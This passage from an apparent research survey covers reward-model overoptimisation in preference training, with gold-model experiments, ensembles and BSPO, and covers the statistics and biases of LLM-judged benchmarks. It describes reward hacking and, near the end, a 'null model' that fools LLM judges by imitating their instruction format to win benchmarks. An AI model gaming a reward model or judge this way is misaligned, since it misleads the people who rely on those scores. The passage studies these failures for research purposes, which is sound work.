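The gold model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI project on training models to follow instructions. A 1.2-billion-parameter policy based on GPT-3 wrote pairs of responses to each prompt. The response with the higher gold score always counted as the winner, so the labels contained no random noise. Gao and colleagues collected 100,000 comparisons, set aside a tenth for validation, and trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on the rest. They optimised the policy against each proxy, by best-of-N sampling or by PPO, and scored the results with the gold model. PPO ran without a KL penalty in all but one set of experiments. Afterwards they shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to a variance of 1.

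One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A proxy with 12 million parameters picked "A sponge" from 10 responses, with a proxy reward of 0.23 and a gold reward of 0.48. From 100 responses, it picked an answer about a tornado, with a proxy reward of 0.90 and a gold reward of −0.34. But the gold reward rose again, to 0.55, when the proxy picked an answer about potholes from 30,000 responses. Results for single prompts are erratic, and the regular pattern appears only in averages over many prompts.

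### The fitted curves

Gao and colleagues described those averages with two formulas. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the starting policy, and let $R$ be the average gold reward. Then

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d),$$

for best-of-N sampling and reinforcement learning respectively. The coefficient $\alpha$ governs the early gain and $\beta$ governs how strongly further optimisation erodes it. This $\beta$ is a fitted number and has nothing to do with the penalty coefficient in DPO.

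The best-of-N curve peaks at $d = \alpha/2\beta$, with a height of $\alpha^2/4\beta$. Halving $\beta$ therefore doubles the highest true reward and quadruples the KL divergence at which it occurs. The reinforcement-learning curve peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, so its peak shifts even more when $\beta$ changes.

Gao and colleagues chose the formulas by trying several, so a close fit would prove little by itself. The best-of-$N$ formula has stronger support because they settled on it using data up to $N = 1{,}000$ (about 6 nats), and it then correctly predicted the results up to $N = 60{,}000$ (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning is less certain, and it cannot be right for policies that have barely moved from the initial policy, because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$.

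Larger proxies had a smaller $\beta$ under both kinds of optimisation, so the true reward climbed higher and began to fall later. The coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the parameter count, except for $\alpha_{\text{RL}}$, which hardly changed.

More preference data also raised the gold reward, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, proxies of every size did little better than guessing, which gives a validation loss of 0.693. New comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. One pass through 2,000 comparisons reduced the loss to 0.686 and four passes reduced it to 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 different comparisons reduced it to 0.655. Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the coefficients depend on the amount of data. Aouad and colleagues later partly addressed this with their square-root-of-log law for the peak.

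Other researchers have reproduced the rise and fall with openly available models. For example, *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) reports it for PPO with a 1.3-billion-parameter proxy and a 6.7-billion-parameter gold model, averaged over three training runs.

### Equal divergence is not equal optimisation

PPO needed far more KL divergence than best-of-N sampling to raise the gold reward by the same amount, and also to lower it by the same amount through over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues concluded that KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing how hard two methods have optimised. When they plotted gold reward against proxy reward instead, the two methods looked much more alike, and PPO reached a higher peak. A plot of gold reward against KL divergence is still informative, but it favours methods that use less divergence. At a small fixed divergence,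 best-of-N can look better than PPO even though PPO produces better responses if it is stopped at the right moment.

Adding a KL penalty to PPO raised the proxy reward at a given divergence but not the gold reward. The penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early would. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend heavily on their settings, and later experiments with ensembles found a small penalty useful.

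Gao and colleagues also used their formula to estimate the benefit of collecting fresh comparisons during training. If a developer retrains the proxy so that $k$ successive proxies each cover an equal part of the distance $d$, the final gold reward should be higher by $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$. Each doubling of $k$ adds about $0.69\,\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d$, so each additional proxy adds less than the one before. They assumed that the coefficients stay the same from round to round but did not test this. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), likewise reports that retraining slows overoptimisation but brings smaller gains each time.

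### Direct methods, with GPT-4 as the scorer

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) looked for the same curve in methods without a separate reward model. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC. SLiC replaces DPO's logistic loss with a hinge loss, which is zero once the preferred summary's implicit reward is at least 1 higher than the rejected summary's. They ran each method for one pass through the comparisons at each of seven penalty strengths.

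People had supplied the preference labels, but GPT-4 scored the results by comparing each model's summaries with those in the dataset, so this is not a pure gold-model experiment. A falling win rate could partly mean that the policy was learning human preferences that GPT-4 does not share. Gao and colleagues' design rules this out because the same model provides both the labels and the scores.

For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the KL divergence grew. In most runs with weak penalties, the 6.9-billion-parameter models did best after a quarter of the data, then got worse as their divergence kept increasing. The smallest models got worse almost at once. IPO declined least, and at the largest size it showed little or no decline. Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted the win rates with half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence. But a quadratic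 in $d$, the form of the best-of-N formula, fitted about as well as the reinforcement-learning formula, so the data support the rise and fall more firmly than any particular equation for it.

A study that gives every direct method one full pass through the data may therefore be comparing policies after their performance has peaked. This would favour IPO, which declines less, and stopping DPO earlier might remove IPO's advantage. Choosing the stopping point is difficult without an outside score. Within each model size, Rafailov and colleagues found no clear relation between the win rate and either the training loss or how accurately the implicit reward ranked pairs. The best stopping point also varies between experiments. In later ones by Barla and colleagues, DPO's win rate peaked only after a few passes.

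Rafailov and colleagues attribute the problem to the data placing too few constraints on the policy. Suppose a dataset contains only two comparisons, both between responses A and B, and each response wins once. DPO's loss is lowest when training has changed the probabilities of A and B by the same factor. A policy that splits its probability evenly between A and B satisfies this condition, and so does a policy that gives almost all of its probability to a third response that isn't in the dataset.

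### Accidents of one reward model

A reward model's errors may come from chance features of a single training run, such as the random initial weights or the order of the data, or they may be errors that any similar model would learn from the same comparisons. Combining the scores of several reward models in an ensemble can help distinguish these explanations, because it mainly removes errors that the models do not share.

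*Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* tested ensembles in an experiment with a 7-billion-parameter gold model and a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. The researchers flipped a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement among human raters. They trained five proxy reward models on the same data, varying only the random seed, and combined their scores by taking the mean, the minimum, or the mean minus a multiple of the variance.

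With proxy reward models of 44 million parameters, gold reward did not decline under best-of-N sampling, even with 12,500 responses per prompt, when the ensemble's scores were combined by taking the minimum or by penalising variance. When the labels were noisy, the ensembles' final gold reward was up to about 75% higher than the average for single proxies. Without noise, it was about 30% higher. Taking the plain mean of the ensemble's scores still led to overoptimisation on noisy labels, because one member's large error can raise the average.

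The decline was harder to prevent with PPO. The minimum and the variance penalty reduced it, but eliminating it also required a KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.01. A single proxy needed a coefficient of 0.2, which lowered gold reward considerably. All five proxies had learned from the same flipped labels, so the improvement must have come from cancelling errors specific to individual training runs. These errors evidently caused much of the harm in this setting.

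Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion with human preference labels. They pretrained five T5 models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. Their accuracies on held-out data were nearly identical, with standard deviations of at most 1.2 percentage points. Yet on both summarisation and dialogue, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked different responses highest out of the same 16 more than half the time. Their scores diverged further as reinforcement learning changed the policy.

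Eisenstein and colleagues scored the policies with a larger T5 reward model. This model was trained on the same data as the small ones and might share their errors, so they also used PaLM 2, a general language model, as a judge. Ensembles whose members came from different pretraining runs did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both did better than single reward models.

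Some failures persisted in every ensemble. Policies trained for factual consistency wrote summaries that were too short, policies trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and dialogue policies gave formulaic answers. All members of the ensemble overrated these responses, so combining their scores could not correct the error. The experiments also showed that a reward model overrates responses chosen by another model from the same pretraining run. Researchers will therefore underestimate overoptimisation if they score a policy with a model that shares a pretraining run with the reward model used to train it.

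### Accuracy as a guide to policy quality

Researchers comparing training methods usually pick a reward model that is accurate on held-out comparisons. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) tested how well this accuracy predicts the quality of the resulting policy. They trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Each model served as the gold model for the other nine, which gave 90 gold-proxy pairs. For each pair, they divided the gain in gold reward from optimising the proxy by the gain from optimising the gold model itself with the same settings.

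The rank correlation between a reward model's accuracy and the quality of the resulting policy was 0.75 for best-of-N sampling and 0.61 for PPO. Accuracy therefore accounted for only about 37% of the variance in the policies' ranks under PPO. For mathematics prompts under PPO, the correlation was 0.15. Using more responses per prompt in the test set made accuracy a better predictor, even with the same annotation budget. Since the ten reward models shared an architecture and differed mainly in their flipped labels, these figures may not hold for reward models that differ in other ways.

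In a newer gold-model study, *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) found cases in which the more accurate reward model was the worse one to train on. They trained policies to write stories with online DPO, in which a judge picks the better of two new responses from the current policy. The judges were Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, trained on labels from a 32-billion-parameter gold model. Some gave a verdict immediately, while others wrote out their reasoning first.

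At every size, the reasoning judges agreed with the gold model more often than the judges that answered at once. But in seven of eight matched settings, the judges that answered at once produced the policy with the higher peak rating from the gold model. The average lead was 126 points on the Elo scale, a rating computed from wins and losses, which on the usual version of the scale means winning about 67% of comparisons. The two kinds of judge also differed in their training method, so the experiment does not show that reasoning itself caused the difference. Within the reasoning group, however, a 4-billion-parameter judge with 79.2% accuracy trained a better policy than a later checkpoint of the same judge, which had 82.3% accuracy.

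The stopping point could also reverse a ranking. A policy trained with a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge peaked at 803 points and fell to 501 by step 460. The same policy trained with an off-the-shelf version of that judge peaked lower but scored 542 at step 460. Training with judges larger than the policy still improved it, which agrees with Gao and colleagues' finding that larger proxies do less harm.

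### A comparison decided by the reward model

In *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (Dai, Chen and colleagues, 2025), overoptimisation determined the outcome of a comparison between PPO and DPO. A gold model based on Llama 3 8B labelled 30,000 comparisons to train proxy reward models with 0.8, 1.1 and 2.7 billion parameters. When standard PPO was run from Alpaca-7B without a KL penalty, the proxy reward kept rising after the gold reward began to fall.

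DPO's responses beat the starting policy's 65.9% of the time, and PPO's responses beat them 62.3%. Dai and colleagues attribute PPO's weak result to severe overoptimisation of the proxy, which DPO avoids because it has no separate reward model to exploit.

Their own method, behaviour-supported policy optimisation (BSPO), provides some evidence for this explanation. BSPO updates the policy as PPO does but values unfamiliar text differently. The proxy learns both to score responses and to predict the next token in its training data. When the policy writes a token that the proxy gives a probability below about 0.0001, BSPO assigns it a value lower than any normal response could earn. The policy therefore learns to avoid text unlike the proxy's training data.

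The reason is that the proxy judged unfamiliar text poorly. In one run, it agreed with the gold model on 76% of pairs whose responses contained only familiar tokens, but on 58% of pairs with unfamiliar ones. Two repeats gave 72% versus 62% and 75% versus 59%. The share of responses with unfamiliar tokens grew as PPO training went on.

BSPO's gold reward rose throughout training with all three proxies, and DPO won only 26.3% of comparisons against BSPO. A method built on PPO can beat DPO when it handles the proxy's errors better, so PPO's loss to DPO is weak evidence about the algorithm itself. This argument would be stronger if Dai and colleagues had also compared DPO with PPO stopped at its peak, or with PPO under a well-chosen KL penalty.

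Dai and colleagues then repeated part of the experiment with GPT-4o in the role of the human. They trained a 7-billion-parameter reward model on an existing preference dataset and used it to train policies with PPO, BSPO and an ensemble that used its members' lowest score. GPT-4o compared the policies at two points in training. The table gives their win rates against the starting policy.

| Method | After 79 steps | After 158 steps |
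|---|---|---|
| PPO | 50.8% | 46.8% |
| Ensemble minimum | 53.2% | 51.8% |
| BSPO | 57.5% | 61.5% |

The learned reward increased for all three methods, but only BSPO kept improving when GPT-4o was the judge. PPO's four-point drop fits the gold-model result but is weak evidence, because chance alone can easily move a win rate by two or three points on a few hundred prompts. BSPO's lead is more convincing, because it won 63.1% of comparisons against PPO at the later point. This check did not include DPO, so it does not confirm that DPO beats PPO.

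### Dose, response and the choice of gold model

In a gold-model experiment, the experimenter decides how far to optimise and can change the proxy's size or training data while keeping the gold model fixed. When the gap between proxy reward and gold reward then widens with more optimisation and narrows with a better proxy, the experimenter can attribute the change to those choices. Comparisons of published models do not allow this, because the models differ in too many ways at once.

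The design cannot show that people would agree with the gold model. Gao and colleagues pointed out that their experiments omit another kind of overoptimisation, which arises when the labels do not match what people want. Dai and colleagues note that gold models also tend to be more consistent than human raters. Flipping labels at random reproduces only part of this difference.

Even another language model may rank policies differently from the gold model. Raychev and colleagues examined two settings in which policies trained by judges that answered immediately led by 135 and 269 Elo points under the gold model. On the usual Elo scale, those leads mean winning about 68% and 82% of comparisons. A different, larger Qwen3 judge preferred the same policies in only 42 of 80 comparisons, or 52.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 63%. The sample is too small to establish which policies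 are better, but the second judge did not reproduce the large lead found with the gold model.

The gold model was itself a Qwen3 model that answered immediately, so it may have shared preferences with the judges whose policies it rated highest. It also rated repetitive writing highly. In the setting with the 135-point lead, 94% of the stories the favoured policy wrote at its peak began with the same line.

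## Noise and bias in benchmarks scored by language-model judges

Most papers that introduce a preference-optimisation method have no gold model. They report scores on public benchmarks in which a language model judges the responses, usually some combination of these three:

| Benchmark | Prompts | Opponent | Usual judge | Reported score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2 | 805 | GPT-4 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate, raw and length-controlled |
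| Arena-Hard v0.1 | 500 | GPT-4-0314 | GPT-4 Turbo | Win rate |
| MT-Bench | 80, each with a follow-up | None | GPT-4 | Mean rating out of 10 |

AlpacaEval 2 takes its prompts from five existing instruction datasets. Arena-Hard takes harder prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous models. AlpacaEval 2 uses the same model as baseline and judge, so the judge compares each new response with one of its own.

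Researchers rarely compare two training methods directly on these benchmarks. They measure each method's win rate against the same opponent and subtract one rate from the other, so the difference contains the errors of both measurements.

### Sampling error

If a model truly beats the opponent on a share $w$ of prompts, its measured win rate on $n$ independently chosen prompts has a standard error of

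$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{w(1-w)}{n}}.$$

The standard error of a win rate near 50% is 1.8 percentage points on 805 prompts, 2.2 on 500 and 3.5 on 200. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors on each side of the measured win rate. The standard error includes the randomness of the sampled response and of the verdict, but not variation between training runs.

Published standard errors agree with the formula. *Uniform Information Density-Based Preference Optimization* (Li and Xu, 2026) reports a standard error of 1.75 points for a model that won 56.2% of its AlpacaEval 2 comparisons, exactly what the formula gives. *LSC-DPO* (Qu, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports 1.0 to 1.2 points for models, most of which won fewer than a quarter of their comparisons. The error is smaller when the win rate is far from 50%, and also when the judge gives a probability, as AlpacaEval 2's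 usual judge does, instead of an all-or-nothing verdict.

The standard error of the difference between two separately measured win rates near 50% is $1.8 \times \sqrt{2}$, or about 2.5 points, on 805 prompts, so chance alone often produces leads of less than 5 points. When Qu and colleagues trained a dozen methods on Llama 3 8B, DPO, SimPO and two variants of DPO all had length-controlled win rates between 19.2% and 19.7%, which are too close for the benchmark to rank. SimPO was 0.5 points ahead of DPO on that model but 0.4 points behind on a second base model, Qwen3 8B.

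A paired analysis can do better. A hard prompt tends to defeat both methods and an easy one tends to let both win, so an unlucky selection of prompts lowers both win rates together. Subtraction cancels this shared luck. Let $d$ be the share of prompts on which exactly one of the two methods beats the opponent, and $\delta$ the difference between their win rates. With all-or-nothing verdicts,

$$\mathrm{SE}(\text{difference}) = \sqrt{\frac{d-\delta^2}{n}}.$$

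Prompts on which both methods win or both lose add nothing to the difference. If the two methods' results are unrelated and both win about half the time, $d$, the share of prompts on which they differ, is 0.5 and the standard error is again 2.5 points. If they differ on only a tenth of the prompts, the standard error falls to 1.1 points. Readers need the verdicts for each prompt to calculate this, because they cannot work out $d$ from two published averages.

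Even a paired analysis needs about 39,000 prompts if $d$ is 0.5, or about 7,900 if $d$ is 0.1, to have an 80% chance of detecting a one-point lead at the usual 5% threshold. AlpacaEval 2 has 805 prompts, so a one-point lead on it amounts to about eight prompts.

### Gains of about one point

Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment*, reported gains of this size. Their method, ComPO, refines a model that has already had preference training. It tries small random changes to the output layer, checks which of them make the preferred response more likely and the rejected one less likely, and combines the successful changes into an update. They applied it to three existing SimPO models:

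| Starting model | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 40.2% → 42.3% | 20.8% → 22.0% |
| Llama 3 8B | 48.7% → 49.5% | 36.3% → 37.3% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.4% → 62.4% | 61.1% → 61.1% |

None of these gains exceeds 2.5 points, which would be one standard error on AlpacaEval 2 for separate measurements. But ComPO changes only about 1% of the output layer's entries, so its responses may often resemble SimPO's, which would make $d$ small. The gains are also in the same direction for all three models. If the three results count as independent, the average length-controlled gain of 1.6 points has a standard error of about 1.4 when $d$ is 0.5, which makes it unremarkable, and about 0.6 when $d$ is 0.1, which makes it fairly good evidence of an improvement. Chen and colleagues gave only point estimates for these comparisons, so it remains unclear whether the improvement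 is real.

The headline score for ComPO applied to a DPO-trained Mistral model is 26.2%, which equals the best of five runs. The mean of those runs was 25.0%, and using it would cut the gain over DPO from 2.0 points to 0.9.

MT-Bench is even less precise. If ratings vary between questions with a standard deviation of 2 points, the mean over 80 questions has a standard error of 0.22. ComPO's gains over SimPO on MT-Bench were 0.02, 0.04 and 0.02.

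Some researchers use fewer prompts to save money. Cho, Ahn and Yun (2026), in *PLC-DPO*, used only the first 200 of AlpacaEval's 805 prompts when they had to pay for a commercial judge. On those prompts, PLC-DPO, a version of DPO that tries to detect and reverse mislabelled preference pairs, won 56.75% of comparisons with ordinary DPO. ROPO, another method for noisy labels, won 56.50%. Ties counted as half a win, so the gap is half a win in 200 comparisons, which one tie in place of a loss would produce. PLC-DPO's 95% interval runs from about 50% to 64%, which barely establishes that it beats DPO on this test.

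Using only the first 200 prompts, a quarter of the set, doubles the standard error and may also make the sample unrepresentative. The prompts come from five datasets, so the first 200 represent the rest only if the prompts' order is unrelated to their source. A random sample of 200 would avoid this dependence on order without requiring more judgements.

### Verdicts that are wrong at random

The calculations so far describe how precisely a benchmark measures the judge's preferences. The judge may also disagree with the people whose preferences matter. Suppose it picks the response that people would prefer with probability $q$, whichever method wrote that response. A method with a true win rate of $w$ then wins a verdict either because it deserves to and the judge is right, or because it doesn't and the judge is wrong:

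$$w_{\text{observed}} = wq + (1-w)(1-q) = (1-q) + (2q-1)\,w.$$

If a judge picks the better response with probability $q = 0.7$, a true win rate of 60% appears as $0.3 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 54\%$. This shrinks the margin above 50% from ten points to four but barely changes the sampling error. The number of prompts needed to detect a margin grows with its inverse square, so it rises by a factor of $(10/4)^2$, or about six. An 80% chance of detection takes about 200 prompts with a perfect judge and about 1,200 with this one. With AlpacaEval 2's 805 prompts, this judge gives a chance of about 60%.

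An accuracy of 70% is realistic for a cheap judge. In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) compared GPT-4o mini's verdicts with nearly 10,000 recorded preferences from Chatbot Arena. They found an average Youden's $J$ of 0.41, where $J$ is the judge's accuracy when the first response is better plus its accuracy when the second is better, minus one. If the two accuracies are equal, $J$ is $2q-1$, so $q$ is about 0.7.

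Anyone who knows $q$ can invert the formula to recover the true win rate, here $(0.54-0.3)/0.4 = 0.6$. This is a special case of the Rogan–Gladen correction, which epidemiologists devised for imperfect screening tests. It restores the size of the lead but not the lost precision, because dividing by 0.4 also multiplies the sampling error by 2.5. A standard error of 1.8 points becomes 4.4, and uncertainty about $q$ adds to it.

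Random errors of this kind shrink the difference between any two methods by the factor $2q-1$, so a five-point lead appears as two points when $q=0.7$. They cannot reverse the ranking over enough comparisons.

### Errors that favour one side

The conclusion changes if the judge's accuracy depends on which method wrote the better response. Suppose the judge is right 80% of the time when method A's response is better and 60% of the time when method B's is. If A truly wins 40% of direct comparisons, it gets

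$$0.8 \times 0.4 + 0.4 \times 0.6 = 56\%$$

of the verdicts. On 805 prompts this is more than three standard errors above 50%. The worse method has won a statistically significant victory, which more prompts would not undo.

Response length is the best-documented source of bias in language-model judges. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary responses ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%, depending on how verbosely it was told to answer. This bias is a serious problem when comparing preference-optimisation methods because many of them make responses longer.

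Correcting for response length reversed a ranking in Li and Xu's experiments. Their method, UIDPO, rewards particular patterns in how information is spread through a text, and they tried two versions of the reward on Mistral 7B. One version produced responses nearly twice as long as the other and had the higher raw win rate, 33.3% against 23.2%. After the correction, its win rate was 31.3%, against 34.3% for the version with shorter responses.

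The correction, which Dubois and colleagues introduced, fits a logistic regression to the judge's verdicts. In simplified form, the probability that the model wins on prompt $x$ is

$$\sigma\big(\theta + \phi \tanh(\Delta_x/s) + \psi\gamma_x\big),$$

where $\theta$ is the model's general advantage over the opponent, $\Delta_x$ is the difference in length between the two responses, $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference, and $\gamma_x$ is the prompt's difficulty. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction with $\Delta_x$ set to zero. It estimates how often the model would win if its responses were as long as the opponent's. In the verbosity experiment, the correction narrowed the range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena's human votes from 0.94 to 0.98.

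The narrowed range still spans nearly ten points, so some sensitivity to verbosity remains. The regression also does not identify why long responses win. If they win partly because they contain more useful information, the correction removes some credit for real quality along with the bias. It adjusts only for length, so a judge's preference for headings, lists or a confident tone can still affect the scores. A high correlation across many different chatbots does not guarantee an accurate comparison of two versions of one model that differ by a point or two.

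Judges may also favour the response in a particular position, such as the first. This bias distorts comparisons most when a study always shows the new method's response in the same position. Randomising the order, as Cho and colleagues did, turns the bias into random error. For example, a judge that picks the first response regardless of quality on a fifth of the prompts, and is right on the rest, is 90% accurate under random ordering. Arena-Hard collects verdicts in both orders, which cancels a constant preference for one position but requires twice as many judgements.

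None of these corrections makes a score trustworthy by itself, as an extreme case shows. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gives the same response to every prompt. The response doesn't answer any of the prompts. It imitates the format of the judge's instructions, so that the judge misreads where the material it has to compare begins and ends. The null model reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2, and scored 83.0% on Arena-Hard and 9.55 on MT-Bench.

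Zheng and colleagues designed the response to deceive the judge, and ordinary preference training is unlikely to produce a similar one. Their result shows that high scores on all three benchmarks don't guarantee good responses, but it doesn't imply that published gains are fake. The length correction failed because something other than length misled the judge.

### What happens when the judge changes

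If judges have different biases, changing the judge can change the ranking. Li and Xu scored SimPO and UIDPO on AlpacaEval 2 with two judges, keeping the prompts and the opponent the same. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, SimPO led 51.9% to 49.0% on length-controlled win rate. With Llama 3.3 70B, UIDPO led 63.2% to 60.8%. Each lead is about one standard error, so the reversal may be due to chance. Li and Xu called the methods comparable.

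The overall rise of 9 to 14 points is harder to attribute to chance. GPT-4 Turbo may favour the opponent's responses because it generated them, or Llama 3.3 may favour the two trained models' responses because they are also Llama models. The rise was five points larger for UIDPO, so it does not cancel out when the two models are compared.

Qu and colleagues found a much larger change when they re-evaluated models that Meng and colleagues had released with the SimPO paper. These models all started from one supervised baseline, Llama 3 8B trained to imitate good responses, and each then had preference training with a different method. The re-evaluation used two versions of Arena-Hard:

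| Model | v0.1 prompts | v2.0 hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised baseline | 26.4% | 9.2% |
| CPO | 22.4% | 7.4% |
| SimPO | 20.1% | 1.8% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 2.3% |
| R-DPO | 14.5% | 1.4% |
| IPO | 13.4% | 1.4% |
| ORPO | 12.4% | 1.1% |
| KTO | 10.3% | 0.7% |
| SLiC-HF | 7.7% | 0.5% |

Every preference-trained model scored below the baseline in both settings. The 95% intervals on the v0.1 prompts extend at most about two points to each side, so sampling error cannot explain the baseline's lead over most of the other models.

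The v0.1 setting used the original prompts and opponent, GPT-4-0314. Qu and colleagues used GPT-4.1 as the judge because OpenAI had retired the preview version of GPT-4 Turbo used in earlier studies. In the v2.0 setting, the prompts also changed, and the opponent was OpenAI's o3-mini. The models under test used the weights that Meng and colleagues had released.

Most of the reversal comes from the change in the baseline's score. With GPT-4 Turbo as the judge, Chen and colleagues measured a score of 4.1% on Arena-Hard for the baseline, Meng and colleagues' supervised model, and 12.1% for a DPO model they trained from it. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, the baseline scored 22 points higher, while the released DPO model scored only about four points higher than Chen and colleagues' DPO model had.

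GPT-4.1 does not give lower scores to preference-trained models in general. Chen and colleagues also used it as an Arena-Hard judge for three newer models, and DPO scored above the starting model each time, by 13.1 points for Qwen3 4B and by about 2 points for each of the other two. GPT-4.1 may penalise some fault in the SimPO study's models that GPT-4 Turbo did not. The baseline's responses may also have differed between the two evaluations, for example because of a different prompt template or length limit. Scoring the new responses with GPT-4 Turbo would separate these explanations, but that judge is no longer available.

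The re-evaluation is therefore strong evidence that Arena-Hard scores from different set-ups are not interchangeable, but weaker evidence that preference training made these models worse. SimPO kept its lead over DPO on the v0.1 prompts and fell slightly behind on the v2.0 prompts, where the intervals overlap. Qu and colleagues responded by leaving Arena-Hard out of their main evaluation and relying on AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench. That makes their results easier to compare with earlier ones but doesn't show which benchmark measured the models accurately.

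A smaller case from Chen and colleagues supports the same conclusion. On a DPO-trained Mistral model, ComPO lowered the Arena-Hard score from 14.4% to 10.5% when GPT-4 Turbo was the judge. They suggested that the judge favoured DPO's longer responses. With GPT-4.1 as the judge, DPO scored 10.4% and ComPO averaged 10.8% over five runs, a negligible gain.

### Adding judges

One remedy is to use several judges. If three judges each have an accuracy of 70% and make independent errors, their majority verdict is right 78% of the time. A true win rate of 60% appears as about 56%, compared with 54% with one judge, and the number of prompts needed to detect the lead drops from about 1,200 to about 600. Each prompt needs three verdicts, however, so the total number of verdicts rises from about 1,200 to about 1,800. Extra judges therefore help on a benchmark with a fixed set of prompts, but a researcher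 with an unlimited supply would do better to use one judge on more prompts.

A majority vote does not remove errors that the judges share, just as the ensembles of Eisenstein and colleagues did not remove errors that their reward models shared. Choosing judges from different developers and reporting each judge's results separately is therefore more informative.

Cho and colleagues used a second judge for part of their study. Their main judge was an open reward model, and on the 80 prompts of the Vicuna benchmark PLC-DPO won 76.9% of its comparisons with DPO. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 judged the same responses, PLC-DPO won 61.3%. It still won most comparisons, but its margin above 50% fell from 27 points to 11. The reward model may have overrated PLC-DPO, or Claude may have made more random errors, which would pull its result towards 50%. Either way, a reader who saw only the first figure would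 have been too confident about the size of the improvement.

### Calibrating a cheap judge

Confidence intervals do not reveal a judge's bias. Landesberg and Narayan scored all the responses with GPT-4.1 nano and treated scores from GPT-5, which cost about 16 times as much, as correct. In 50 repetitions, the 95% intervals computed from GPT-4.1 nano's raw scores never contained the correct value.

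Their remedy is to calibrate the cheap judge on a small sample. GPT-5 scores perhaps 5% of the responses, and a regression learns to predict its score $Y$ from the cheap judge's score $S$, optionally together with the response's length. The fitted function $f$ then converts the cheap scores of all $n$ responses. Because $f$ may be slightly off, the final estimate adds its average error on the labelled sample $L$:

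$$\hat V = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} f(S_i) + \frac{1}{|L|}\sum_{i\in L}\big(Y_i - f^{(-i)}(S_i)\big).$$

The function $f^{(-i)}$ is $f$ fitted without response $i$, so that overfitting to the sample does not hide the regression's errors. The researcher obtains an interval by resampling the data many times and refitting $f$ each time, so that the interval includes uncertainty about the calibration.

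Landesberg and Narayan tested the procedure on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts and five systems. These were Llama 3.3 70B, the same model with a different random seed, the same model with a different system prompt, the much larger Llama 3.1 405B, and a system designed to be unhelpful. The calibrated intervals contained the correct value about 95% of the time.

The effect on rankings was smaller. Averaged over all sample sizes and labelling budgets, raw scores put 90.9% of pairs of systems in the right order, calibrated scores 91.8%, and calibrated scores that also used length 94.4%. Most of the improvement came from correcting for length. Some of the five systems differed greatly in quality, which makes ranking them easier than separating two training methods a point apart.

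The main risk in comparing methods is that a calibration learned on one policy's responses fails on another's. If a method learns a style that the cheap judge overrates, the same cheap score corresponds to a lower correct score than before. Landesberg and Narayan test for this by collecting 50 to 200 expensive labels for each policy and checking whether the average error of $f$ is zero. The calibration passed for the system with a different prompt and for the larger model, but failed for the unhelpful system, which it overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o mini also failed a test on programming tasks, where it overrated its own outputs by 0.065.

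This check estimates the bias difference between two methods directly, but with a small sample it can detect only large differences. If the errors of $f$ have a standard deviation of 0.2, then 100 independent labels for each method give the estimated bias difference a standard error of 0.028, or nearly three points on a 100-point scale. Reducing it to one point would take 800 labels per method. A researcher who can afford that many expensive labels might compare the methods on those labels alone.

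Calibration also uses more of the judge's information than the Rogan–Gladen correction, which treats every verdict as a win or loss. On the Chatbot Arena preferences, both methods gave intervals with close to the intended coverage, but the calibrated intervals were ±1.5 points and the Rogan–Gladen intervals ±13.5 points. This advantage depends on the labelled sample being representative. When Landesberg and Narayan calibrated on data in which the first response won 30% of the time and tested on data in which it won about 51%, the calibrated estimate was 14 points too low. The Rogan–Gladen estimate stayed within a point of the truth because it relies only on the judge's accuracy on wins and on losses, which doesn't depend on how common each is.

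The five-system test used GPT-5's scores as the correct ones. Calibration moves a cheap judge's scores towards those of a better judge, so any preference GPT-5 has that people don't share remains in the result. To remove such preferences, researchers would have to get people to label the small sample.

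## Repeated training runs and equal tuning

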